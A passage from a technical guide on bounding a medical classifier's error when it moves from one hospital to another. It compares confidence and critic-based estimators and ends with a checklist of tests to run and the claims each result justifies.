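| Method | Average gap | Safe predictions | Safe with domain-adversarial training |
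|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 10% | 3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.6 points | 29% | 20% |
| Critic on features (Rosenfeld and Garg) | 28.4 points | 100% | 100% |
| Critic on logits (Rosenfeld and Garg) | 15.3 points | 99% | 75% |
| Critic on logits (Mishra and Liu) | 11.9 points | 93% | 73% |

The confidence methods are clearly biased towards optimism, since they are safe less than half the time, and an estimator that was too high as often as too low would be safe half the time. The critics are much safer, but their bounds are loose. Mishra and Liu's version is tighter but fails more often. It is safe 93% of the time, below the 99% that $\delta=0.01$ should give. For a decision about patients, the original critic on features is the most cautious choice, but a bound that is 28 points too high will often be useless.

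The random sample of 230 labels described earlier has a margin of only 10 points and needs no assumption about critics. If B can get that many labels, it should do so before relying on a critic.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, bound the error at B using the distance that A's records must move to become B's, plus a term for changes in the labels. Their bound also covers regression and noisy labels, but it requires a limit on how quickly the model's output can change with its input. Estimating the label term takes labels from both hospitals, so the bound helps explain a loss of accuracy after labels arrive but can't replace them beforehand.

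### A checklist

#### What to record before testing

- The exact version of the model and of the software that prepares its inputs. If either changes, the result no longer applies.
- For a proven test, the concept class, the assumed training marginal and the neighbourhood. For a critic, whether it uses features or logits, and why some critic of this kind should contradict the network at least as much as the true rule does.
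- Whether A used any of B's images in training. If A used a domain-adversarial method, a low discrepancy is weak evidence.
- The highest acceptable error, the value of $\delta$ and the number of tests planned, since the tests share the total failure probability.
- The number of held-out images. With 1,000 from each hospital and $\delta=0.01$, the sampling allowance is 10.7 points. If the network's error at A is 5%, the bound can't fall below 15.7% unless the critic's discrepancy is negative.

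#### What to run

1. Look for faults in the data, such as different units or missing values recorded as 0.
2. Run a proven test if the model and A's data come close to its assumptions, as they may for a risk score based on a few measurements.
3. Otherwise, train critics with several losses and starting points, and use the largest discrepancy on held-out images. This needs no correction for repeated testing, because extra critics can only raise the bound.
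4. Check that the search can succeed. Take held-out labelled images from A on which the network does badly, such as those from an old scanner, and treat them as B's. If the resulting bound is below the known error, the critic isn't good enough. Passing this check doesn't prove that the critic will succeed on B's images.
5. If B has fewer than about 100 records, use Detectron as an alarm.
6. Label a random sample of B's images if possible.

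#### What B may claim afterwards

| Result | Justified claim |
|---|---|
| A proven test accepts | The error at B is within the stated bound if the assumptions hold. The procedure issues a false certificate with probability at most $\delta$. |
| The critic's bound is below the limit | The error is below the limit if the true rule contradicts the network no more than the critic does. |
| Detectron raises no alarm | This batch gave no evidence of a harmful shift. The result sets no limit on the error. |
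| Detectron or a general detector raises an alarm | The populations probably differ. The model may still work. |
| A confidence method predicts 90% accuracy | The estimate is 90%, and the true accuracy may well be lower. |
| The model does well on a random labelled sample | The error is within the sampling margin of the measured rate, for the population and period of the sample. |
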